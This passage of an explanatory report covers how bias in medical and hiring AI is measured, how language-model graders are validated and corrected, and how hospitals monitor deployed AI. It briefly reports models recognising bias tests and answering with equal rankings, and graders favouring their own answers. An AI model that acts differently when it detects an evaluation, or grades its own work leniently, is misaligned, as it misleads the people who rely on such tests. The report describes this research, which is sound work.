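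Raters within each group rarely agreed on which answers were biased. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 for physicians, 0.12 for equity experts and 0.02 for consumers. Randolph's kappa was 0.74 for physicians, but it, like Gwet's AC1, overstates agreement when one verdict is rare. Two physicians' verdicts matched 87% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 86%. The overall rate at which each group flagged bias is therefore more informative than a list of the answers it flagged.

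Raters judging counterfactual pairs disagreed partly about the medicine. Equity experts agreed no better than chance on whether the ideal answers to the two questions differed (alpha −0.07), and physicians did only somewhat better (0.28). Raters who disagree about this will often disagree about bias too.

The raters also missed bias that the researchers knew was there. Nine of the questions came from earlier work on racial myths in medicine, and Med-PaLM 2 answered one of them by repeating a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White people. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it, so a majority vote would have passed it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended outdated kidney-function formulas that adjust for race. Pfohl and colleagues mention fatigue and the breadth of the rubric as possible reasons, and the typical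 physician spent about a minute on each item. An organisation can measure how often its own raters miss bias by including a few answers with known bias.

### Later studies by human raters

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) applied the single-answer and counterfactual rubrics to the care of seriously ill and dying patients. Three specialists rated answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced in July 2024. They reported bias in 33% of ratings on 100 adversarial questions (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) and 26% of ratings on 84 counterfactual pairs (20% to 32%).

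In one pair of questions about whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, the patient was White in one version and Hispanic in the other. GPT-4o recommended opioids both times, but for the Hispanic patient it added advice about cultural factors and possible fears of addiction. All three raters said the ideal answers were the same, the actual answers differed in content, and the pair showed bias. But one rater marked only stereotyping, another also marked potential withholding of care, and the third marked four kinds of bias.

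The example is less clear-cut than the raters' unanimous verdict suggests. GPT-4o also raised addiction for the White patient, advising the doctor to consider any history of substance use disorders, but it linked addiction to culture only for the Hispanic patient. Mentioning ethnicity in a question for no clinical reason may also lead the model to discuss it, when a patient's ordinary notes might not.

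If bias is the only problem raters can report, they may report it when an answer is just poor. The reviewers in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* could mark a response as inappropriate because of safety, privacy, accuracy or bias problems, and could choose more than one. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changes only a patient's pronouns and compares the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, since the same recommendation can rest on different assumptions about a man and a woman.

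### Counterfactual tests on a large scale

Human raters can read a few hundred pairs, but a program can compare far more when the advice is a category, such as a triage level or a yes/no decision. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which nine language models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

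Several of the differences were towards more care. The models recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients than for the reference group, without a clinical reason. Unnecessary procedures can harm patients too, so a test has to record whether each change is towards more or less care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which covers emergency care for children, counts undertriage and overtriage separately.

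A language model can also change its advice when nothing about the patient changes. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how often this happens when models choose clinical actions, and found rates between 2.5% and 23.7% for five of the models. If a model gives different advice on 10% of identical repeats and on 11% of pairs in which only race changes, race explains few or none of those changes in advice. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so a consistent lean towards one group is better evidence of bias than the number of changes.

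Young and Matthews (2026) looked for bias in AI advice on pain treatment, an area where US doctors have long undertreated patients from racial minorities. In the larger of the two studies in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, they gave 17 models written cases that stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings were equivalent to within a quarter of a point on a 0–10 scale.

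The results on opioids were less certain, and the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one setup and 93% from another.

These results are compatible with the Mount Sinai findings, because that test also varied housing, income and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which homelessness and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority but race did not. The Mount Sinai test also used different models and asked for different kinds of advice, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show whether models have become fairer.

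Hiring tests show more clearly how bias has changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically White or Black name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-named applicant for a phone screen in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 2.1% of all pairs, compared with a gap of 1.6 percentage points in a field experiment with large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a correction for testing 14 models. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

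Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models for demographic bias using 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction. Candidates listed first of four gained 0.11 places in the ranking. This effect was at least as large as any demographic effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that order mattered more. An order effect could therefore look like racial bias in a test that always lists the White applicant first.

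Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the requests were for. When the applications were identical except for one detail, the models usually said they were being tested for fairness or bias, even if the detail was a hobby. The models also ranked all such applicants as equal, so the ties don't show whether the models are racially biased. To get a usable result, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality.

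A name is a weak signal of identity, so a bias test that only swaps names can miss gaps between groups. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two models score anonymised interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in the UK and 100 in India. The Indian applicants got lower scores on all four measures, including how employable they seemed, but changing the names in their transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in the interviews, because the Indian applicants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older.

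Comparing two names only with each other can also miss an effect they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names as a control. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. One version of Claude scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either name than with none.

### How the source affects perceived fairness

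How fair people find advice depends partly on who they think gave it. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants identical predictions about whether loan applicants would repay, telling some that the predictions came from a statistical model and others that they came from a human analyst. Participants judged the model to be less fair, less accurate and harder to interpret. The gap widened when the predictions were biased against women, and people rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased algorithm. Raters may therefore report more unfairness in advice they know came from an AI than in the same advice from a colleague, which is another reason to hide the source.

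Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with the AI was more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also judged the process fairer. Two earlier studies had found no difference in perceived fairness between an AI alone and a human working with one, so the effect of adding a person may depend on that person's role.

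Perceived fairness matters because people have to live with the decisions and may want to challenge them. But it cannot replace a comparison of outcomes across groups. Having an official approve every AI recommendation might make the process seem fairer without changing any decision.

### Patterns that no single case can show

A rater who reads one piece of advice can spot a stereotype or a false claim about race, but not a difference in how often groups receive good advice. In the hiring test, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same result in 94% of pairs. When the results differed, the applicant with the Black-sounding name advanced in almost a third of cases. Even a rater who saw both applications in one of these differing pairs could not tell whether the model was biased or just inconsistent.

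A small panel would also have difficulty telling bias from chance. In 200 of these pairs, it could expect about 12 with different results, perhaps eight favouring the White name and four the Black name. A fair coin tossed 12 times would give a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

Outside a test, raters have no second application to compare, because each real applicant has only one name and one history. The same limit applied to the care-management algorithm that predicted cost. A reviewer who opened one Black patient's file would have found a moderate score, moderate costs, and nothing obviously wrong.

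## Language models as raters

A model grader is a language model that applies a rubric in place of a human rater. Organisations use model graders mainly because there is too much output for people to read. For example, testing 18 chatbots three times each on the roughly 1,000 criteria in Hisada and colleagues' Japanese rubrics took about 55,000 yes/no verdicts. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* that human evaluation at such volumes is slow and expensive. A model can also regrade every case whenever the rubric changes.

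### Building a grader

MedQADE, the German clinical benchmark for which Philipp and colleagues collected doctors' ratings, also tested nine models as graders. The models used the same rubric as the doctors, with three labels (correct, incorrect, abstain) and worked examples. For a question about which vitamin matters for blood clotting, for instance, "vitamin K" is correct and "fat-soluble vitamins" is incorrect because it is too general.

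The prompt told each model to act as a medical expert and supplied the question, a reference answer for orientation and five answers to judge separately. The output format allowed only the three labels, so that a program could read the results. Without such a constraint, the software has to interpret unclear replies. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), two graders debated which of two answers was better, and the software counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. It did not record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent benefit came from the debate.

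Finally, the organisation validates the grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels on the same cases. Hisada's team tried nine set-ups on 997 judgments settled by doctors and chose the one with the best agreement, a 27-billion-parameter open model with its reasoning mode switched off. The rubric should be final before anyone collects these labels, because labels based on an early draft cannot validate a grader that uses a later one. Ashktorab and colleagues describe "criteria drift", in which people revise their criteria as they read more outputs.

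Validation of a model grader applies only to the version tested. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model as graders and found no reliable improvement between releases. No grader was best on all four of their datasets. A vendor can also change the model without any change by the user. Philipp's team requested Gemini 3 Flash under the name "gemini-flash-latest", which could later refer to a different model. An organisation that tracks grades from a model over time should therefore rerun the grader on its labelled cases after each update, or it may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the advice.

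### Agreement with experts

The best grader on MedQADE, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to a typical doctor. It agreed with the majority verdict of ten doctors with a kappa of 0.694 (95% confidence interval 0.619 to 0.754), while each doctor's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. The other eight graders ranged from 0.327 to 0.616. The answers were short and filled a single gap in a sentence, which made them much easier to grade than a page of clinical advice.

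The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference to how good a model looks. Kappa between two doctors was only 0.612, because both sets of ratings contain noise that a majority verdict partly removes. GPT-5.4 Mini, at 0.616, looks as good as a doctor by that standard but falls short of the 0.709 benchmark. Hisada and colleagues used the easier comparison, agreement between two doctors. All nine of their graders agreed with the settled verdicts better than two doctors agreed with each other before discussion (kappa 0.70 for the chosen grader and 0.51 for the doctors). This does not show that the graders were better than doctors, since nobody reported how well each doctor matched the settled verdicts.

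Results outside medicine also depend on the task. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.753 for the best grader and 0.920 for humans. On a set of technical support questions, the best grader reached 0.620 and humans 0.562.

### Known biases

Language models often favour their own answers when grading. On MedQADE, four of the five models that both wrote and graded answers marked their own as correct more often than graders from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4.4 points harsher on its own answers. In five of six comparisons, graders also marked a related model's answers as correct more often than graders from other families did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Some of these gaps may be general leniency, because the calculation does not subtract how generous each grader was with unrelated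 models' answers. A model may also pass its own mistake because the gap in knowledge that caused it also affects the grading. In either case, a hospital gets a more credible grade from a model unrelated to the one it is testing.

Graders can also respond to the order and length of answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest model they tested changed its verdict 32% of the time, and the MiniMax models changed theirs 12% to 15% of the time. Bias towards answers padded with harmless filler fell from 55% to about 13%. Stronger models were less biased on this test, but an organisation still needs to grade each pair in both orders. On rating scales, graders tend to avoid the extreme categories, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), so very bad advice can get a mediocre score.

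The doctors in Philipp's study abstained more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine language models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the doctors, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The two smallest models abstained most often, but not clearly more often on harder questions. An organisation therefore cannot rely on the models' abstentions to find the cases that a doctor should check.

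As with human panels, adding more graders helps little when they make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues ran the smallest model repeatedly on the same comparisons and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Philipp's team searched for the best combination of graders on MedQADE and found a panel of five that raised kappa by 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone.

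### Correcting a fault rate

An organisation can correct for a biased grader without building a better one. For a yes/no fault, such as an unsafe dose, it needs the grader's sensitivity (the share of faulty answers it flags) and specificity (the share of sound answers it passes). The flagged answers consist of faulty ones that the grader caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

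Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 20% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true rate of faulty answers is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or 14.3%. In 1,000 answers, the grader catches 114 of 143 faulty ones and wrongly flags 86 of 857 sound ones, for a total of 200 flags.

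Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose doctors measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity on 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, and the grader then read 10,000 new ones. By the basic version of the paper's formula, the 95% interval around 14.3% runs from about 7% to 22%. If the doctors had instead rated 200 random answers themselves and found the same rate, the interval would run from about 9% to 19%, so using the grader would have made the estimate less precise.

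Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for its corrected grades to beat an equal number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Graders are more useful when the organisation repeats the measurement, because it can reuse the sensitivity and specificity each month even if the fault rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

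### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of many model grades:

corrected average = mean model grade on all cases + mean (human score − model grade) on the labelled cases

Suppose a grader gives 10,000 letters an average score of 4.1 out of 5. Doctors score a random 200 of them and average 3.6, while the grader's average for the same 200 is 4.0. The doctors' average is 0.4 lower, so subtracting 0.4 from 4.1 gives a corrected average of 3.7. This is higher than the doctors' 3.6 because the grader scored the 200 letters slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that graders are biased and removing the bias statistically.

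The labelled cases must be a random sample, or the organisation must reweight them. If it deliberately chose letters with many errors, the average difference on those letters may not apply to the rest. Lee and colleagues show that this can bias prediction-powered inference, but that the sensitivity and specificity formula stays correct if the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled letters.

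The method gains precision only if model grades track human scores closely. A newer version, PPI++, gives the model grades a weight from zero to one, so a poor grader has little influence. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbots 68% of the time, with a correlation of 0.18. At that correlation, even the best weight would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 3%.

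### When the correction fails for a group

Either correction can be wrong for a group even when it is right for the whole population. In this invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients belong to group B, and the grader misses half of the faulty advice they receive.

| | Group A (9,000) | Group B (1,000) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fault rate | 10.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 86.7% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
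| Grader's specificity | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Share flagged | 17.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Rate after the overall correction | 11.0% | 11.4% | 11.0% |

The corrected overall rate is exactly right, but the corrected group rates show almost no difference, even though group B gets faulty advice twice as often as group A. Average scores have the same problem. If a grader scores letters 0.4 points too high overall, but scores letters to patients who need an interpreter a full point too high, subtracting 0.4 still leaves those letters 0.6 points too high.

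A shared correction can even leave a comparison with the wrong sign. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the model Mistral Large grade biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the false gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but much better with Qwen's. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of patients.

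The remedy is to label enough cases from each group to estimate a separate correction, which may require oversampling small groups. This can still fail with a poor grader. In Fiedler's test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts a grader's confidence for many groups at once, including some that nobody has named. The method can miss a group if the text it analyses carries too little information about the grader's errors there, so the researchers recommend adding known groups explicitly.

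### Is matching human agreement enough?

Many validation studies accept a model as a grader if it agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. This is more sensible than requiring perfect agreement, which no human rater achieves either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes this a statistical test: it leaves out each human in turn and checks whether the model or that person better matches the remaining raters. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, a panel of models passed this test against three legal experts on 50 answers.

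*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaced one human rating per case with a model's. The model passed if this didn't reduce agreement in the panel by more than a small margin. Models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

Low human agreement makes the standard easier to meet. The experts in *LEXam* had a weighted kappa of only 0.49, so the models had to match raters who often differed. The margin in Omar's test also widens as humans disagree more, and Omar's team recommends the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The physicians who looked for bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09, so matching them would have been very little evidence that a grader could detect bias.

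Some disagreement arises because raters must choose one label when several are reasonable, and people and models may choose differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as graders of toxic comments. The grader selected by the usual agreement checks performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several acceptable labels. Corrections based on forced single labels have the same weakness.

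A model grader can also agree with doctors as often as they agree with one another, yet make different kinds of error. Doctors who make different mistakes can outvote one another, but a grader may repeat one mistake on every case of a certain type, and grading more cases will not remove it. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench judgments, so a grader could disagree with them just as often while missing a rare but dangerous error every time. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest testing each group separately.

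An error that the grader and the doctors share, such as a bad rubric, does not lower their agreement. In one of Hisada's cases, a user in Japan had acute chest pain. The plain translation of the rubric gave points for recommending Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of 54 chatbot responses met that criterion. After doctors changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 did. Doctors who strictly followed the translated rubric would have rejected all 54 responses, as the grader did, so agreement would have been perfect and neither formula would have corrected anything.

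## What a monitoring dashboard measures

Raters and model graders judge the content of advice one case at a time, while a monitoring dashboard counts what happened across all cases, mostly from records that the organisation's software already keeps. A dashboard can show within hours that a tool has stopped running, but it may take months to show that the advice has become less accurate, because the outcomes have to happen first.

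### From logs to action

In 2021, a large academic health system in the US Midwest began using a model to prevent falls among older people leaving the emergency department. The model estimates each patient's risk of returning because of a fall within six months. If the risk is above a threshold, an alert interrupts the discharge, and the doctor can refer the patient to a falls clinic or decline with one click. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (Hekman and colleagues, 2024) describes the dashboard the team built to monitor this tool.

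| Part | In the falls tool |
|---|---|
| Input | Health records of eligible older patients |
| Advice | A risk score from 0 to 1, with an alert above the threshold |
| User action | The doctor orders or rejects a referral |
| Outcome | The patient attends the clinic, and may return with a fall within six months |
| Metric | Referrals per week |
| Target | An average of five, to suit the clinic's capacity |
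| Owner | The operational leadership team |
| Action | Raise or lower the risk score that sets off an alert |

The team also had to link each score to the referral and clinic visit that followed it. A cancelled referral could mean that the patient had refused or that someone had ordered it twice. Schedulers recorded their reasons in a structured field, free-text comments, and separate notes that the team had not expected. A program searched the notes for phrases such as "patient not interested at this time", and staff confirmed the matches. When a patient with a "duplicate" order had reached the clinic, the team attached the completed visit to that order so that the dashboard would not count the patient as lost.

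A join can also miss outcomes recorded elsewhere. If a patient falls and goes to an emergency department in another health system that doesn't share data with the first, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### Stanford's three layers

Stanford Health Care sorts its metrics into system integrity (whether the software runs), performance (whether its output is accurate) and impact (whether patients or staff benefit). Engineers are responsible for system integrity, data scientists and informaticists for performance, and business analysts and the tool's owner share responsibility for impact. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) explains that each tool's monitoring plan names the metrics, the review dates, the people responsible, and what they should do when a metric changes. Twelve tools had such plans, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*,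 a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

For predictive models, the integrity metrics include uptime and errors, and the performance metrics include sensitivity and positive predictive value. The impact metrics depend on what the tool is for. One Stanford model flags laboratory tests that are probably unnecessary. Even if it identified them perfectly, it would have no effect if doctors dismissed every alert. According to *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide from the risk-management vendor Censinet, the model's monitoring plan tracks how often doctors accept or override the alert, along with their comments.

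Another Stanford model is used to find patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. An impact review found that some of its process metrics were below the required thresholds. Staff changed the workflow around the model, and the rate of diagnostic work-ups improved, according to OwnYourAI.

The plan for a generative tool needs different performance checks. Stanford's hospice screen uses a language model to read the records of hospital patients and suggest who may be suitable for hospice care, which is for people near the end of life. It runs on ChatEHR, a system that connects language models to patient records. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe how Stanford monitors it in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*:

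- System integrity: the software logs how many records it processes, how long each takes, and any errors. Staff also extract some test patients' records again from time to time and compare them with the originals, which can expose a broken data feed.
- Performance: clinicians labelled a set of test cases before launch, and the team reruns these whenever the underlying language model changes. In daily use, clinicians say whether they agree that a flagged patient is or may become suitable. Their feedback was 81% positive.
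- Impact: doctors referred 20% of the patients whom clinicians had confirmed to inpatient hospice care.

Clinicians can answer a flag with "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant", among other options. If "Not relevant" becomes too common, staff adjust or retire the tool, according to Censinet.

The 81% is close to a positive predictive value, so it does not measure how many suitable patients the screen missed. The labelled test cases can measure this if they include enough suitable patients. The 20% is also hard to judge alone, because a patient who "may become" suitable may not need a referral yet.

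A good target for one tool may be a bad one for another. Stanford also screens for infections after surgery, where the target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of flags, because the team chose to accept many false alarms to miss few infections. The same rate in the hospice screen would suggest a serious problem.

Open-ended use is harder to monitor because nobody knows in advance what people will ask. ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record, so the team sorts the logged questions by task and then checks the common ones. About 30% were requests for summaries. When users rated summaries of a patient's history, they gave a thumbs-up 72.6% of the time. But when Shah and colleagues compared the claims in 719 summaries with the underlying records, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, and half the summaries had at least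 two. Users may have missed these errors or thought them harmless. Only about 5% of users gave any feedback, so their ratings may not be typical.

### Following patients or watching many models

The falls dashboard follows patients through five steps: eligible, flagged, referred, scheduled and seen. Its main display is an alluvial chart, in which the width of each stream shows how many patients continue or drop out at each step. The losses compound, so if doctors refer half of the flagged patients, the clinic schedules half of those, and half of those attend, only one flagged patient in eight is seen, however accurate the model is.

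Hekman and colleagues used the chart to find problems that an accuracy figure would not have revealed. Doctors were referring patients who were in hospice care or already attending the falls clinic, so the team excluded both groups from the alerts. More people than expected said they were not interested, so the team rewrote the explanation in patients' discharge papers. That change was too recent for the team to evaluate.

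Vanderbilt University Medical Center built its dashboard, VAMOS, to monitor AI across a health system. It has a page for each model and summaries that users can expand, according to Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025). Staff set limits for metrics such as accuracy, drift, response to alerts and fairness. When a metric crosses its limit, they can investigate, update or pause the model, or notify the teams that use it.

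Peter Embi, who leads the work, compares it to monitoring medicines for side effects after approval. In Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, he describes a plan for hospitals to share what they find. A hospital with many Hispanic patients, for instance, might notice a fault in an algorithm before other hospitals that use it. This sharing is still a hope for the network, and Embi calls the current dashboard "a 1.0 version".

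With a shared platform, a hospital doesn't have to build a new dashboard for every tool. But standard metrics probably wouldn't have shown why patients never reached the falls clinic, because schedulers recorded many of the reasons in free-text notes.

### Measuring drift in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of how far a model's inputs have moved from a baseline. The team divides a variable such as age into bins, then compares each bin's current share of patients (a, for actual) with its share in the baseline period (e, for expected):

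PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose half of the patients were 65 or older in the baseline period, and 70% are now.

| Age | e | a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 65 or older | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.169 |

None of the products can be negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives a PSI above 0.25 as a sample alarm rule. In this example, the older group would have to reach about 74% of patients to trigger that alarm.

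A fixed PSI threshold is not adjusted for sample size. With ten equally filled bins, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.25 more than half the time for a sample of 30 new patients, but almost never for a sample of 400.

The PSI also does not show what caused the change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. The logs show far fewer page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a fault in the data pipeline may be corrupting the numbers, in which case someone has to repair it. The drift alarm looks the same in all three cases,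 so the engineers also need error logs and the marketing calendar to find the cause. The change of troponin test in Toronto could have set off the same alarm.

### Separating change from chance

A control chart shows whether a monthly figure has moved further than chance would usually take it. For a proportion p based on n cases a month, the usual limits are three standard errors either side of the baseline:

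limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a tool normally flags 10% of patients and handles 400 cases a month. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the limits are 5.5% and 14.5%. A month with 50 flags (12.5%) is within the limits, but one with 60 (15%) is outside them and should be investigated. If nothing has changed, a month falls outside the limits only about 0.3% of the time, so a hospital with 20 such charts would expect less than one false alarm a year.

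The wide limits make the chart slow to detect modest changes. If the true rate rose from 10% to 13%, the monthly rate would have less than a one in five chance of crossing the upper limit in any given month, so staff would typically wait several months for an alarm. With only 100 cases a month, the limits widen to 1% and 19%.

Hekman and colleagues used control charts to check whether doctors were making about five referrals a week. When there were too few, the team adjusted the risk threshold and tracked how the numbers of flags, referrals and appointments changed.

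Control limits are based on a tool's usual results, which may never have been good enough. A tool that has always missed 40% of cases can keep missing 40% without triggering an alarm, so the hospital also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the tool's past results.

### Before the outcomes arrive

The falls dashboard has no accuracy figure because the team must wait six months to learn whether each patient returned with a fall. The team cannot calculate accuracy for January's patients until the end of July. An earlier estimate would understate how often the alerts are correct, because a flagged patient who returns with a fall in the fourth month would count as a false alarm at two months.

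In the meantime, a team can track whether the software runs, how many inputs are missing, whether inputs or scores have drifted, how many alerts the tool sends, and what users do with them. Clinicians can also label a small sample of cases. Drift alarms can be useful before outcomes are known. Censinet describes a study of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals in which researchers looked for shifts in the data without waiting for outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model that predicted deaths in hospital did better when they kept updating it based on these checks than when they left it unchanged.

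A model's accuracy can change even when its inputs are stable. Leest and colleagues distinguish drift in a model's inputs or predictions from concept drift, a change in P(Y | X), which is the probability of outcome Y for a person with inputs X. Suppose 100 patients a month have a predicted fall risk of 20%, and 20 of them fall. Then an icy winter begins and 30 fall. If the model has no data on the weather, and the patients' ages, diagnoses and medicines are the same as before, it will give the same scores and the PSI will be zero. The model now underestimates the risk by a third, and the error shows only in the outcomes. Overall accuracy can also stay steady while results are worse for some ethnic groups, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025).

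A Stanford group has developed a way to estimate how far to trust a radiology tool on each scan before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, May 2026) describes the method for a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five other models with different designs, trained for the same task, also analyze each scan, and a program counts how many agree with the tool. The method works with commercial products because the hospital needs only the tool's output.

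When the tool reports bleeding and all five models agree, the radiologist can be more confident in the result. Agreement from three or four models makes no difference, and agreement from two or fewer is a reason to set the tool's answer aside and read the scan as usual. When the tool reports no bleeding, confidence falls only if all five models disagree.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this method on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared tool.

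| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Of the tool's 592 errors, 138 (23%) went undetected, though Fang and colleagues describe these as a small percentage of all scans. Most involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding, which led all six models to the wrong result.

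The warnings also take up radiologists' time. For scans that the tool marked clear, warnings could raise accuracy by a relative 3.4% when 30% of patients had bleeding, roughly the rate in Stanford's emergency department. False alarms occurred in 1.1% of cases. When 5% of patients had bleeding, which is typical of Stanford's outpatients, the relative gain was 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4% of cases. To achieve these gains, radiologists would have to correct the errors they are warned about.

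The method still depends on labelled data, since the five models were trained on as many as 18,370 labelled scans. It also worked less well for some gender, age and racial groups. The researchers suggest that hospitals could track agreement over weeks or months, because a sudden shift might mean a new scanner or a different mix of patients was affecting the tool. But agreement might stay high if the change caused the same errors in all six models.

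### How common monitoring is, and what it costs

Few health systems seem to monitor AI as closely as Stanford does. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most institutions described ad hoc methods. One informaticist recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check a tool once a year. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) found no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. Censinet says fewer than 15% of healthcare organisations have structured monitoring, but it sells software for managing AI risk and took the figure from another source.

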